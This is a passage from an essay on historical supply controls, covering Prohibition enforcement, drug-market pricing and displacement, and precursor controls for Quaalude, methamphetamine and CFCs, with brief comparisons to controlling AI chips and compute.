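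However well officials ran the permit system, it could not control the whole alcohol supply. Thirty companies controlled the supply of legal alcohol, but anyone could make more from sugar and yeast. Advanced AI chips are different because people cannot make them at home.

### Stills, breweries and kitchens

By 1931, illicit distilling had overtaken industrial alcohol as the main source of liquor. Federal officers seized 2,375 stills in 1913 and six times as many in 1929. With state seizures included, the 1929 total was more than twelve times the 1913 figure. Stigler's warning about counting enforcement activity applies to these figures. The commission thought that the increase reflected growth in illegal production at least as much as stricter enforcement, and that no fewer stills were operating after a campaign than before it.

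The larger operators treated seizures as a business expense and soon recovered the cost of a new plant. They hired lawyers for arrested workers, paid their fines, supported their families if they went to prison and rehired them afterwards.

Suppliers of raw materials profited from this trade. Output of corn sugar, which had few lawful uses, grew sixfold between 1919 and 1929, and most of it seems to have gone into illicit whisky. Manufacturers also sold wort, a liquid that becomes beer when yeast is added. Because wort contained no alcohol, the Volstead Act did not effectively control it. Many otherwise law-abiding people in these industries gained a financial interest in weak enforcement.

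Beer leaked out of the legal breweries too. A brewery that made near beer had large tanks of real beer on the premises, and a worker with a hose could fill near-beer kegs from them. Punishing the brewery by revoking its permit could make matters worse, because inspectors could enter a brewery with a permit whenever they liked but needed a search warrant to enter one without. It was hard to gather enough evidence for a warrant without getting inside.

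At home, people brewed beer from malt syrup, made wine from grapes and distilled cheap, poor-quality spirits. Some started by making alcohol for themselves, then supplied their neighbours and eventually sold to bootleggers. To stop them, agents would have needed to search houses on a scale that the constitution did not allow and the public would not have tolerated. The commission accepted that the government had virtually abandoned enforcement in the home, and suggested education instead.

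Medicinal liquor was a smaller leak. From 1921 a doctor could write no more than a hundred prescriptions for liquor in ninety days, and a patient could receive no more than a pint of spirits every ten days. Some pharmacies bought books of prescription forms that doctors had already signed. Honest doctors resented having to state a patient's illness on a form that went into public files. Some refused to take out permits and told patients to find their own liquor. By 1931, the commission saw no serious problem with sacramental wine.

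### The enforcement service

The federal government gave the job of enforcing Prohibition to the tax authority, the Bureau of Internal Revenue, which had almost no time to prepare. Congress exempted Prohibition agents from the civil service rules, so politicians could hand out the posts as favours. In 1920, most agents earned between $1,200 and $2,000 a year. Even senior staff received no special training until 1927.

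| Year to June | All staff | Enforcement staff | Annual turnover of enforcement staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 2,285 | 1,372 | 96% | $7.1 million |
| 1924 | 3,261 | 1,939 | 28% | $9.0 million |
| 1927 | 3,981 | 2,577 | 38% | $13.3 million |
| 1930 | 4,386 | 2,836 | 23% | $15.0 million |

The staff figures leave out field agents who worked on narcotics, but about a tenth of the budget went to narcotics work. The Coast Guard and customs service had separate budgets. Between 1921 and 1925, 184 men held the 48 state director posts. When Congress brought the service under civil service rules in 1927, existing staff had to take an examination, and 59% of those who took it failed.

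The service made 17,972 appointments in its first ten and a half years and dismissed 1,604 people for cause, about one for every eleven appointments. The grounds included bribery, extortion, theft and perjury. The true number of corrupt agents must have been higher, since both parties to a bribe want to keep it secret. In a separate statement, one of the commissioners, Henry Anderson, cited estimates that the illegal trade took in two to three billion dollars a year. Even the lower figure was more than a hundred times the service's budget. An agent who started in 1930 earned $2,300 a year and could double his income by taking a few bribes to ignore violations.

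Agents mostly caught the people who ran stills or drove lorries, and rarely the people who financed them. A Philadelphia grand jury in 1928 and 1929 traced one distribution network from New York to Minnesota. Building a case against such a network took skilled investigators many months, whereas an agent could add to his arrest record in an afternoon by raiding a speakeasy (an illegal bar). The commission considered these raids largely useless because the organisers soon opened another bar. It thought more specialists in conspiracy cases would do the most good.

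The courts could not keep up even with the small cases. Federal convictions under the Act doubled from 17,962 in the year to June 1921 to 37,018 in the year to June 1926. To clear the backlog, prosecutors offered light penalties in return for guilty pleas, which accounted for more than eight in nine convictions by 1930. In 1929, Congress raised the maximum penalty for a first offence of making or selling liquor tenfold, from six months and $1,000 to five years and $10,000. This could do little where the courts had no time to impose heavier penalties. In 1930, federal courts nationally sent 41% of convicted liquor offenders to prison or jail, but the figure was between 4% and 6% in three congested city districts.

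### States that declined to enforce

The amendment gave Congress and the states "concurrent power" to enforce the ban, and federal officials always said they could not enforce it without the states. Their force of fewer than 3,000 could not police every bar in the country. But the states did not have to help. New York repealed its enforcement law in 1923, Montana in 1926, Wisconsin in 1929 and Massachusetts in 1930. Anderson counted at least eight states, with a quarter of the population, that had no enforcement law, had repealed theirs or had voted to repeal it.

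Other states kept their laws but did not enforce them. In St Louis in 1926, prosecutors brought 670 liquor cases and won 486 convictions, but the authorities carried out only 30 of the sentences. Courts suspended or reduced nearly all of the fines.

Local police sometimes cooperated with federal agents even where the state government was hostile to Prohibition. Maryland had no enforcement law and a governor who opposed Prohibition, but local detectives there regularly held offenders until federal agents could collect them. The commission attributed this sort of help to the tact of federal officials, but the help depended on individuals and could end whenever one of them left.

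The Wickersham Commission drew its best-known conclusion from this record, that a free government can enforce a law "only where and to the extent that it reflects" the general opinion of normally law-abiding people. Those people will then obey it without much pressure, and the police can deal with everyone else. The argument resembles later research on legitimacy, though the commission was thinking of whole communities rather than individuals.

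Its account of how Prohibition lost public support is convincing. Two groups had joined forces to pass the amendment. One thought all drinking was harmful. The other wanted to close the saloons, which brewers often owned and which had a reputation for corrupting the police and local politics. Once the saloons had closed, the second group saw no reason to stop a moderate drinker from having a beer. Reckless raids and shootings by agents turned more people against the law, as did the sight of rich people drinking good imported whisky while poorer people risked poisoning themselves with badly purified industrial alcohol.

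The commission's conclusion is less secure as a general rule. The commission presented it as an axiom without testing it against other explanations, and judged public opinion partly by how many people were breaking the law. Its own survey of the states includes cases that the axiom may not explain. Virginia supported Prohibition, spent money on it and worked well with federal agents, yet arrests for drunkenness in Richmond rose by more than a third in five years. In Kansas, which had banned alcohol for half a century, enforcement was good in most rural counties but poor in the larger towns. City people may have disagreed with the rest of their state, which would fit the axiom, but cities also offered bootleggers more customers, more places to hide and larger profits.

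The commission compared alcohol mainly with narcotics. The narcotics trade was also very profitable and was easier to conceal, but the commission saw no special difficulty in enforcing the drug laws, because nearly everybody supported them. The later growth of the illegal drug trade suggests that the commission put too much weight on public support and too little on profit.

### The case that Prohibition did some good

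The commission opposed repeal. Some members thought that Prohibition had never had a fair test, because the government ran it badly for the first seven years. Some evidence supports this view. Turnover fell after 1927, the permit system improved, and judges and prosecutors began to trust the agents more. Diversion of industrial alcohol also fell after peaking in 1926. But illicit distillers were learning to make better whisky more cheaply, so bootleggers needed less industrial alcohol, and nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to better administration.

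Nobody knew how large a competent service would need to be. The commission recommended 60% more agents. The Prohibition administrator asked for only 500 more because he could not train more in the time he had. People closer to the work wanted far more. One state police chief wanted 1,000 federal agents for his state alone, more than a third of the national enforcement staff.

The evidence that Prohibition reduced harm is stronger than its reputation suggests. In 1929, death rates from alcoholism were still well below their level before the ban, though they had risen since the early 1920s. Large employers reported that fewer workers missed work on Mondays and that output had improved. Union leaders attributed much of this to shorter hours and better wages, and the commission partly agreed but still found a real gain. Social workers generally agreed that the families they dealt with were living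 better.

But illegal liquor was more dangerous to drink. *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020) compared American cities that allowed alcohol again at different times after 1933. Repeal in a city was associated with an 11.6% fall in deaths from accidents other than car crashes, a category that includes accidental poisoning. In terms of MacCoun and Reuter's formula, Prohibition reduced the amount of drinking but probably increased the harm done by each drink.

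The commission credited the gains mainly to closing the saloons, and much less to the attempt to stop everyone drinking. Few people wanted the saloons back, and even most campaigners for repeal agreed they should stay closed. The saloons had also been easy to find, often on street corners and near factory gates where men came out with their wages. Speakeasies took over some of their trade, but they had fewer ways to attract customers and charged more than many former saloon customers could afford.

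## Drug prohibition: how illegal sellers price risk and replace lost supply

Unlike Prohibition, the drug laws had broad public support, but they were still expensive to enforce. By the late 2000s, American governments were spending about $40 billion a year on drug control and holding some 500,000 people for drug offences. Caulkins and Reuter (2010), in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, estimated that three-quarters of the money went on enforcement. Enforcement was justified mainly on the grounds that pressure on sellers would make drugs more expensive and harder to find, so people would use less.

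### How risk becomes price

The standard account of how this should work comes from *Risks and Prices* (Reuter and Kleiman, 1986), which treated dealers as business people. Caulkins and MacCoun (2003), in *Limited Rationality and the Limits of Supply Reduction*, set out the argument in steps:

1. People sell drugs mainly to make money, and they need little skill or capital to start.
2. New sellers therefore enter the trade until dealing pays no better than their other options, once they have allowed for its dangers.
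3. Those dangers are costs. Sellers have to replace the drugs and cash that police seize. They also want extra pay for facing prison and violence, much as deep-sea divers want extra pay for dangerous work.
4. Ordinary business costs are tiny by comparison, so these costs determine how much each seller adds to the price before passing the drug on. The user ends up paying for all of them.

Together these costs make up the risk premium. In this model, tougher enforcement raises the premium, and the higher price reduces drug use.

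A smuggler who loses a share *p* of his loads to seizure has to send 1/(1 − *p*) loads, on average, to deliver one. To break even, he must sell each delivered load for at least 1/(1 − *p*) times what it costs to buy and ship one. This multiple is the break-even markup. If the police seize a third of all drugs, the markup is 1.5, and the trade ships 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that people use. According to the Wickersham Commission, liquor smugglers could profit by landing one boatload in five, which implies a *p* of 0.8 and a markup of 5. Those are the losses they could bear, and their actual losses may have been much lower.

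Seizing one load in ten raises the break-even price by only 11%, while seizing nine in ten multiplies it by ten. The formula also gives the highest share of loads that smugglers can lose without losing money, which is 1 minus the cost of a load divided by its selling price. Caulkins and Reuter put the price of a kilogram of cocaine at under $1,500 on leaving Colombia and about $15,000 in Miami. If smugglers had no costs besides buying the cocaine, they could lose nine kilograms in ten and still break even. Smugglers who sold AI chips for twice their original price would lose money if the authorities seized more than half of the chips.

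Prison adds a second term. In Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, the break-even price is:

P = (*c* + A + *p*F) / (1 − *p*)

Here *c* is the ordinary cost of a load, A is what the seller spends on avoiding detection, *p* is the chance of being caught and losing the load, and F is the punishment expressed in money. As an invented example, suppose a boatload of liquor costs $1,000 to buy and ship, and the authorities catch four boats in five. Leaving out A, the liquor on the fifth boat must sell for $5,000 to cover the cost of all five loads. Now suppose each captured crew also goes to prison, and would need at least $2,000 to accept the term. Four prison terms add $8,000, so the surviving load must bring in $13,000, of which $12,000 is risk premium.

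The premium compensates sellers only on average. Caulkins and Reuter imagine dealers who face a 50% chance of a prison term that they would accept $500,000 to serve. Each therefore charges an extra $250,000. Half stay free and keep the money, while the other half go to prison with only half the compensation they would have demanded. The dealers who stay free are easy to notice, which may help draw others into the trade.

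Caulkins and Reuter also broke down the retail price of cocaine in 1990:

| Component | Share of retail price |
|---|---|
| Price in Colombia | 1% |
| Importing | 12% |
| Labour | about 16% |
| Seizure of drugs and assets | 8–11% |
| Money laundering | 2–4% |
| Packaging, processing and storage | about 2% |
| Compensation for risk of prison | 24% |
| Compensation for risk of violence | 33% |

Most of the cost of importing drugs is also payment for risk, since a courier company would carry a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50.

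Street dealers add far more to the price of each gram than smugglers do. In another of Caulkins and Reuter's examples, a smuggler wants $5 million a year for his risks and a street dealer wants only $50,000. But the smuggler moves 500 kilograms a year and the dealer sells half a kilogram, so the smuggler's risk adds $10 to each gram and the dealer's adds $100.

Seizures at the border may do little to the street price, depending on how sellers pass on the cost. Suppose heroin costs $50,000 a kilogram at the border and $500,000 on the street, and better border control adds $25,000 to the border price. If wholesalers pass on only the extra $25,000, the street price rises by about 5%. If their other costs depend on the value of the drugs they handle, as the risk of theft does, the street price could rise by 50%. Cocaine prices in the 1980s fitted the second pattern, but they were falling at every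 level of the trade, perhaps for some common reason. Caulkins and Reuter regard the question as open.

### More prison, cheaper cocaine

According to the model, cocaine should have become much more expensive after 1985. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that a cocaine seller's risk of prison was more than five times as high in 2005 as in 1985. Yet the price, adjusted for purity and inflation, had fallen to about a quarter of its earlier level. Market growth can't explain away the increase in risk, because the estimated number of frequent cocaine users fell by about a third between 1988 and 2000.

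One explanation is that the cocaine market was still young in the early 1980s. Prices may have started well above the long-run cost of supply, then fallen as smugglers found better routes and full-time street dealers replaced people who sold to friends. Sales may also have grown faster than policing. If a market grows tenfold while enforcement grows fivefold, the risk per kilogram halves. A young market would explain why prices fell fastest in the 1980s, but not why they kept falling after the market stopped growing.

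Suppliers may also have become more efficient. Caulkins, Reuter and Taylor (2006), in *Can Supply Restrictions Lower Price?*, doubt that this explains much of the later fall in drug prices. Dealers probably learn most in their first few years, and relatively few new ones entered the trade after the late 1980s.

Less violence would have lowered the price too. Dealers and users were getting older, and violence in the United States generally declined after the early 1990s. But compensation for violence made up only a third of the 1990 price, so even an end to all violence would not explain a three-quarters fall. Caulkins, Reuter and Taylor suggest that, in theory, police could also lower the price by imprisoning an especially violent dealer, because his rivals could take over the safest places to sell and would no longer have to protect themselves from him.

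Dealers may also misjudge their risks. Caulkins and MacCoun cite an estimate that a regular street dealer in Washington in the late 1980s made about $27,000 a year after paying for the drugs, and faced a 7% chance of serious injury and a 1.4% chance of being killed. People are bad at weighing immediate cash against rare disasters. A dealer who charges too little for the risk of prison still makes money every week until his arrest, so the market does not quickly correct his mistake. If dealers barely think about longer sentences, those sentences cannot raise prices much. That would fit Nagin's conclusion that lengthening already long sentences deters little crime.

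Finally, enforcement may have raised prices even as other forces pushed them down. Kuziemko and Levitt (2004), in *An empirical analysis of imprisoning drug offenders*, compared cocaine prices across cities and years and estimated that harsher punishment since 1985 had made cocaine 5–15% more expensive. Their 2001 working paper had put the figure at 10–15%. Either is a small effect for a policy that helped to raise the number of drug prisoners fifteenfold between 1980 and 2000.

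Later research has not strengthened the case for tougher enforcement. *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* (Pollack and Reuter, 2014) reviewed studies of enforcement from production to street sales and found little evidence that a higher risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises prices even at the level of the trade that the police target, let alone on the street. The studies were few and had serious weaknesses. *Yet Another Dimension of the Ineffectiveness of Supply-Side Interventions* (Mejía, 2014), a commentary on the review, pointed out that researchers rarely find changes in enforcement that are independent of the drug market. A city may arrest more dealers because drugs there have become cheap, which would hide any effect of the arrests on price. The review therefore does not prove that tougher enforcement has no effect. Pollack and Reuter argue that a belief with so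 little support should not be part of the reason for imprisoning hundreds of thousands of people.

When enforcement raises the price of drugs, it can also raise total spending on them. Becker, Murphy and Grossman put the price elasticity of demand for drugs at about −0.5, so a 10% price rise cuts use by about 5% and raises total spending by about 4.5%. In a competitive market, the extra money goes towards replacing seized drugs, avoiding the police and compensating sellers for punishment. Becker and colleagues concluded that legalising a drug and taxing it heavily might reduce use more than banning it, even though some producers would go underground to avoid the tax.

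### What illegality achieves by itself

Despite the evidence against ever tougher enforcement, Pollack and Reuter accept that prohibition itself raises a drug's price far above the likely legal price. As long as they face some real risk of arrest, illegal sellers can't advertise, sue a supplier who cheats them or safely install packaging machines in a permanent factory. Caulkins and Reuter therefore argue that a ban with modest enforcement achieves most of what prohibition can achieve, and that the United States could halve its drug prisoner population of 500,000 with little effect on drug use.

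Cannabis offers some support for this view. In 1997, American state prisons held about 27,000 people mainly for marijuana offences, while at least 1.1 million people sold the drug. On those figures, sellers could expect about one year in prison for every forty years of selling. Street sellers of cocaine and heroin, by contrast, spent about a fifth of their time locked up. Yet *On Reuter's Contribution to Drug Policy Debate* (Aziani, 2026) reports that commercial legalisation of cannabis in the United States lowered prices and increased consumption among older users. The ban had apparently kept the price up even though it rarely sent sellers to prison. Advertising and stronger products may also explain some of the extra consumption.

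How much prohibition raises prices is less certain. Earlier writers noted that cocaine sold in American cities for hundreds of times the price of the coca leaf in it, and attributed the difference to the law. Miron, in *The Effect of Drug Prohibition on Drug Prices* (2003), showed that some legal goods have similar markups:

| Product | Retail price as a multiple of the farm price |
|---|---|
| Cocaine | 262 |
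| Heroin | 844 |
| Ground coffee | 3–3.5 |
| Espresso drink | 126–148 |
| Hot chocolate in a coffee bar | 441 |
| Beer in a bar | 556 |

If legal cocaine and heroin had the same markup as espresso, cocaine's illegal price would be only about twice its legal price, and heroin's about six times. If legal cocaine had the same markup as ground coffee instead, its illegal price would be about 80 times its legal price. Miron preferred the espresso comparison because people buy street drugs in small, processed amounts, but he admitted that buying an espresso differs in many ways from buying crack.

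Miron also compared street prices of cocaine and heroin with the prices of the small amounts sold legally for medicine and research. After adjusting for a probable monopoly in the legal market, he estimated that prohibition made cocaine about four times as expensive and heroin perhaps nineteen times. Illegal sellers avoid taxes and safety rules, which offsets some of the costs that the ban imposes on them. These price increases are much smaller than earlier estimates, but still far larger than the 5–15% that Kuziemko and Levitt attributed to two decades of harsher punishment.

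### Stopping a market before it forms

Caulkins and Reuter argue that the police can keep a small drug market small much more easily than they can shrink a large one. When a drug is rare, buyers and sellers struggle to find each other, and a few detectives can put every seller at serious risk. New high-level dealers usually learn the trade from existing ones, so arresting a few early may also slow the growth of supply. Once the market is large, buyers know several sellers, and the remaining dealers can order more when the police arrest a competitor.

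Even a major police operation would remove only a small share of the sellers in an established market. About a million Americans a year sold cocaine at retail, or roughly 3,300 in a metropolitan area of a million people, so arresting a few hundred of them at once would remove only about a tenth. In most mathematical models of drug markets, growth becomes self-sustaining early, perhaps at a tenth or a fifth of the market's eventual size. The authorities may not notice a problem until the market has passed that point.

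Caulkins and Reuter give two suggestive examples. The supply of LSD in the United States dried up around 2001, apparently because police had caught a few key producers. Methamphetamine was popular on the West Coast in the mid-1990s but took years to become common in Missouri, whereas legal consumer goods tend to spread quickly. Caulkins and Reuter know of no democratic government that has reduced a national mass market to a small one. Communist China did so with opium in the 1950s, using coercion that a democracy would not accept.

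They also admit there is almost no direct evidence that enforcement stops markets from forming. Researchers can't easily study markets that never appeared, and many drugs may have stayed rare because people didn't like them. Still, the argument gives a reason to apply AI rules before many suppliers exist. It is stronger for training large models, which few companies can do, than for published weights, which people can copy without finding a dealer.

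### Replacing a closed source

Drug supply has repeatedly moved to another country when a government closed one source. Colombia quickly replaced Mexico as the main foreign supplier of marijuana to the United States in the late 1970s, after aircraft sprayed Mexican crops with herbicide. Coca production fell in Peru in the mid-1990s and in Bolivia a few years later, but growth in Colombia made up the difference for years. Mexico, South America, Southwest Asia and Southeast Asia were each the main source of heroin in the United States at some point over 25 years.

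Displacement is easy because production costs little and many people can do it. In the mid-2000s, more than two million people in Afghanistan worked in the opium harvest. There are far fewer smuggling organisations, but many others could take their place. Smugglers can also replace what they lose by sending more, and Aziani notes that more effective seizures could therefore increase total cocaine production.

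But displacement takes time, and a sudden disruption can save lives in the meantime. In Australia, the price of a pure gram of heroin tripled from $750 in 2000 to $2,250 in 2001, and overdoses fell by as much as 80% within three months. The price was still double its old level in 2003. Researchers disagree about whether the police caused the shortage, but earlier events suggest how they might have. In September 2000, Canadian police seized about 100 kilograms of heroin in Vancouver, with no detectable effect on the city's market over the next month. Evidence from the seizure led investigators to a front company in Fiji that served both Canada and Australia. They dismantled it in October and seized another 357 kilograms. Some officials believe this persuaded Asian traffickers to look for easier markets than Australia. If they are right, breaking up the smuggling operation did more to cause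 the shortage than seizing the heroin.

### The iron law and fentanyl

Sellers may also respond to enforcement by changing the product. In 1986 the American drug-law reformer Richard Cowan coined the term "iron law of prohibition" for the idea that stricter enforcement leads to stronger drugs. Suppose the risk premium for smuggling a kilogram of any drug is $10,000. The premium adds $10 to each dose if the kilogram contains 1,000 doses, but only 20 cents if it contains 50,000. Enforcement therefore gives the concentrated product a price advantage.

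Caulkins and MacCoun report Kleiman's suggestion that tougher marijuana enforcement in the 1980s encouraged smugglers to switch to cocaine, which is easier to hide. The usual objection, which they also report, is that if the switch was profitable, smugglers should have made it without pressure from the police. One reply is that people in a secretive market stick to methods their partners know until enforcement makes those methods unworkable. Caulkins and MacCoun think this applies only in particular cases. Cannabis also became more potent after legalisation, which is a further difficulty for the iron law. Companies can have ordinary commercial reasons to sell a stronger product. AI developers likewise have reason to get more capability from each unit of computing, with or without a compute threshold.

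Fentanyl appears to fit the iron law, though traffickers may have had other reasons to adopt it. It is a synthetic opioid roughly fifty times as strong as heroin, so smugglers can hide many doses in a small package. But making it also requires no poppy fields or harvest workers, so traffickers might have preferred it even if heroin had been easy to smuggle. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov et al., 2026) reports that American deaths from synthetic opioids rose more than 25-fold over 15 years, to a peak of 76,000 in 2023.

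The annual rate of fentanyl deaths then fell more than a third by the end of 2024. Vangelov and colleagues combined American and Canadian government data with discussions among users on Reddit, and concluded that a major disruption in supply may explain much of the fall. Fentanyl became scarcer and weaker. According to Bloomberg's *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026), the likely cause was tighter Chinese control of precursors, the chemicals traffickers use to make the drug.

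A shortage of precursors makes the active ingredient more expensive, which gives sellers a reason to dilute it. A simple version of the iron law would predict a stronger product, but the law's reasoning is based on the cost of hiding bulky goods. The law is therefore better understood as a tendency that depends on which cost enforcement raises. It would gain support if traffickers later turned to an even stronger opioid made from chemicals that China does not control.

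Other explanations for the fall in deaths remain plausible. The Cato Institute, which opposes the drug war, praised the study but gave more weight to safer habits among users and wider access to naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* raises the possibility that many of the people at highest risk had already died. These explanations may all be partly right, but they less easily explain the evidence that fentanyl itself became weaker. Most earlier supply disruptions faded within a year or two as suppliers adapted, and by the end of 2024 fentanyl deaths had been falling for only about eighteen months.

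## Controls on goods that few firms can make

Drug dealers are easy to replace, but some drugs depend on an ingredient that only a few factories in the world can make. A government that controls those factories has less need to catch dealers. American officials tried this against the sedative Quaalude in the early 1980s and against methamphetamine in the 1990s. Quaalude largely disappeared, but methamphetamine was scarce for only about eighteen months.

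### How Quaalude disappeared

Quaalude was a brand of methaqualone, which American doctors began prescribing as a sleeping pill in 1965. By the late 1970s many teenagers were taking it with alcohol to get high. In 1981 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) ranked its abuse second only to marijuana's, according to *the quaalude lesson*, from the American television documentary series Frontline. The agency estimated that 80 to 90% of the world's production went into the illegal trade.

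Some of the pills came from the lawful supply. They were stolen from warehouses or obtained with prescriptions that clinics sold for about $100. Others were counterfeits from South America and from illegal American laboratories. The counterfeiters needed methaqualone powder, and Colombian traffickers got theirs from legal factories overseas.

The government restricted the lawful supply of methaqualone first. *Quaalude*, from the history blog Points, recounts that officials put the drug under strict control in 1973, eight years after it went on sale, and that the DEA then cut American companies' annual production quota until it reached zero in 1981. A law President Reagan signed in 1984 ended the drug's use as a medicine.

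To stop the counterfeits, the DEA official Gene Haislip set out to cut off the supply of the powder used to make them. Factories in West Germany, Austria, Hungary and China made the powder, and Haislip persuaded all four governments to shut down the trade. By 1984 the drug had almost vanished from the American market.

No study has separated the effect of closing the powder trade from that of other changes in those years. Frontline relies heavily on Haislip, who believed his own plan had worked. Doctors had already begun to prescribe other sleeping pills, partly because of Quaalude's reputation. Other sedatives were also easy to get, so some users may have switched, and the end of Quaalude doesn't show that people took fewer sedatives overall.

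There is better evidence that the drug stayed away. Points cites a national survey from 2003–2004 in which only one in 25 people who had ever tried Quaalude was under 26, compared with one in six for cocaine and one in five for heroin. Those younger people were small children in 1984, so few Americans can have started using the drug after that. Illegal production continued on a small scale. NBC Bay Area's *Emeryville Lab Busted in Quaalude Cartel Case* describes a later DEA raid on a Californian laboratory that had about 6,000 doses and belonged to a ring whose wealthy customers paid up to $35 a dose. By comparison, the DEA estimated that 20 million pills were on the street in 1980. The control may have worked less well in other countries. Confirm Biosciences' *Methaqualone Addiction & Abuse* mentions counterfeits from South Africa and India as late as 2005, but it is a drug-testing company's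 web page and so weak evidence.

If the DEA's figures are roughly right, Quaalude may be a counterexample for Caulkins and Reuter, who knew of no democratic government that had shrunk a national mass market for a drug to a small one. But the Quaalude market was unusual because it depended so heavily on legal factories.

### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

Methamphetamine is fairly simple to make from either ephedrine or pseudoephedrine. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) explain in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* that making those chemicals takes a complex, large-scale industrial process. Haislip and his colleagues therefore expected the Quaalude approach to work again.

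But both chemicals were also ingredients in popular cold medicines. Frontline's *The Meth Epidemic* puts the cold-medicine business at about $3 billion and describes the industry's resistance to new controls. When Congress first regulated the two chemicals in 1988, it covered bulk powder but not tablets, so traffickers bought tablets. A 1993 law restricted ephedrine tablets and gave the DEA more power over suppliers. The agency shut down American companies that knowingly sold to traffickers, and the Swiss, Czech and Indian governments helped stop diversion from abroad, according to *Methamphetamine Precursor Chemical Control in the 1990s* (1996).

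In mid-1995 these efforts caused a severe shortage. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) used California data to track the drug's price, purity and effects on health.

| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its earlier level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
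| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell 35% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55%, but property and violent crime did not fall substantially. The crime result contradicts an investigation by the newspaper *The Oregonian*, which reported that crime and addiction fell together during this shortage and another in 1998–99, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*.

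The 1995 study mainly compares one period with another, so something else that changed at the same time could have affected the results. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg acknowledge that this makes it particularly hard to tell how long the effects of such an operation last.

Other data mostly support the finding of a real shortage. *Does precursor regulation make a difference?* (Reuter and Caulkins, 2003) reported that emergency-room mentions of methamphetamine fell by 31% nationally while mentions of other drugs rose by 6%, so a general decline in drug use can't explain the drop. In San Diego, the share of male arrestees who tested positive fell from 41% in 1994 to 29% in 1996. But the price data used in the paper showed no increase in 1995.

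Caulkins and Reuter later used a different set of prices and put the increase for the year at 59%. That could be consistent with a brief tripling. If the price tripled for four months and was normal for the other eight, the average for the year would be 67% higher. The shortage was probably real, but the size of the price rise is less certain than the table suggests.

Reuter and Caulkins also argue that the benefit of such an operation depends on how long its effects last as well as on their peak size. If hospital admissions halved and then recovered at a steady rate over eighteen months, the operation would have prevented about four and a half months' worth of ordinary admissions. That would be a real gain for public health, but it would not end the epidemic.

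### Why methamphetamine came back

By 1996 the DEA was reporting that methamphetamine makers had turned to substitute precursors and were diverting shipments from distributors in the United States and abroad. A law passed that year tightened the rules on medicines containing precursors but exempted tablets in blister packs. Another law in 2000 lowered the quantity that triggered the rules but kept the exemption. Dobkin and colleagues conclude that each federal law pushed producers towards whatever source remained unregulated.

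Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states tried to stop people buying the ingredients for methamphetamine at pharmacies. They limited how much cold medicine a customer could buy and made shops keep it out of reach, and most also made buyers show identification. Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one, which makes this better evidence than the 1995 study. The laws reduced the number of laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about 25%. Fewer laboratories also meant less toxic waste. But the price did not rise, and workplace and hospital drug tests showed no drop in use.

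Mexican producers had made up the difference, another case of displacement. IRE's *Meth crisis moves to Mexico* summarises customs data showing that Mexico's imports of pseudoephedrine rose from 66 to 224 tons in five years, roughly double what its cold and allergy sufferers needed. Oregon went further than other states in 2005 by requiring a prescription for pseudoephedrine. The National Drug Intelligence Center's *Oregon High Intensity Drug Trafficking Area Drug Market Analysis* (2007) found that local production had fallen sharply but methamphetamine was no less available. From 2007 to 2015, the US price of a pure gram of methamphetamine fell from $152 to $66, according to *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization*.

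Few factories made the precursors for methamphetamine, but traffickers could get them through several countries and in several lawful products. With Quaalude, all the relevant governments cooperated, and there was no large lawful trade in the powder to protect. Mexico, however, gave the DEA only limited help with methamphetamine in the 1990s.

Demand probably mattered too. Quaalude users could find another sedative, and doctors were losing interest in the drug. Methamphetamine, by contrast, had many dependent users. Caulkins and Reuter note that dependent users are stable customers and account for well over half of the consumption of each major illegal drug. Anyone who found a new source of the ingredients for methamphetamine could therefore still sell it.

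### CFCs: smuggling and a hidden source

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. They damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation, so governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase them out. The European Union banned most production in 1995 and the United States followed in 1996, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. Developing countries had until 2010.

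Other refrigerants were available, but existing air conditioners could not use them, so many car owners still wanted CFCs. The Minnesota Daily reported in 1997 that a pound cost less than $2 in India or Mexico and $13 to $20 on the American black market. By the break-even formula for drug smuggling, a smuggler who bought at $2 and sold at $13 could lose about 85% of his loads before losing money, ignoring other costs. The authorities seized a far smaller share. They had seized 1.5 million pounds in total, while officials thought that 20 million pounds had entered the country in the previous year alone.

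By 1995 CFCs were second only to cocaine among contraband entering the port of Miami. A task force there seized more than a million pounds of the chemicals and won 17 convictions, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Newest item on black market*. One customs agent said the task force had taught smugglers to "try it someplace else", and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Authorities Try to Put Freon Black Market on Ice* reported that smuggling had shifted dramatically towards the Mexican border.

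Yet the Environmental Investigation Agency notes that CFC smuggling later declined. The most likely reason is that people replaced their old cars and refrigerators with new ones that used other gases, so smugglers had fewer customers every year. But when regulators began to phase out HCFCs, a group of gases that had replaced CFCs in many uses, smugglers turned to those. Some of the buyers were established businesses. ICE's *Miami man pleads guilty in illegal refrigerant smuggling operation* describes one case in which the defendant was a senior vice-president responsible for his company's legal purchases of refrigerant.

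The most serious known breach of the treaty came later and involved CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. Scientists discovered it from the air:

1. Instruments at remote sites around the world showed that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than it should have been from 2013. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka reported that emissions had risen by more than 13,000 tonnes a year, about 25% above their average for 2002–2012, according to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*.
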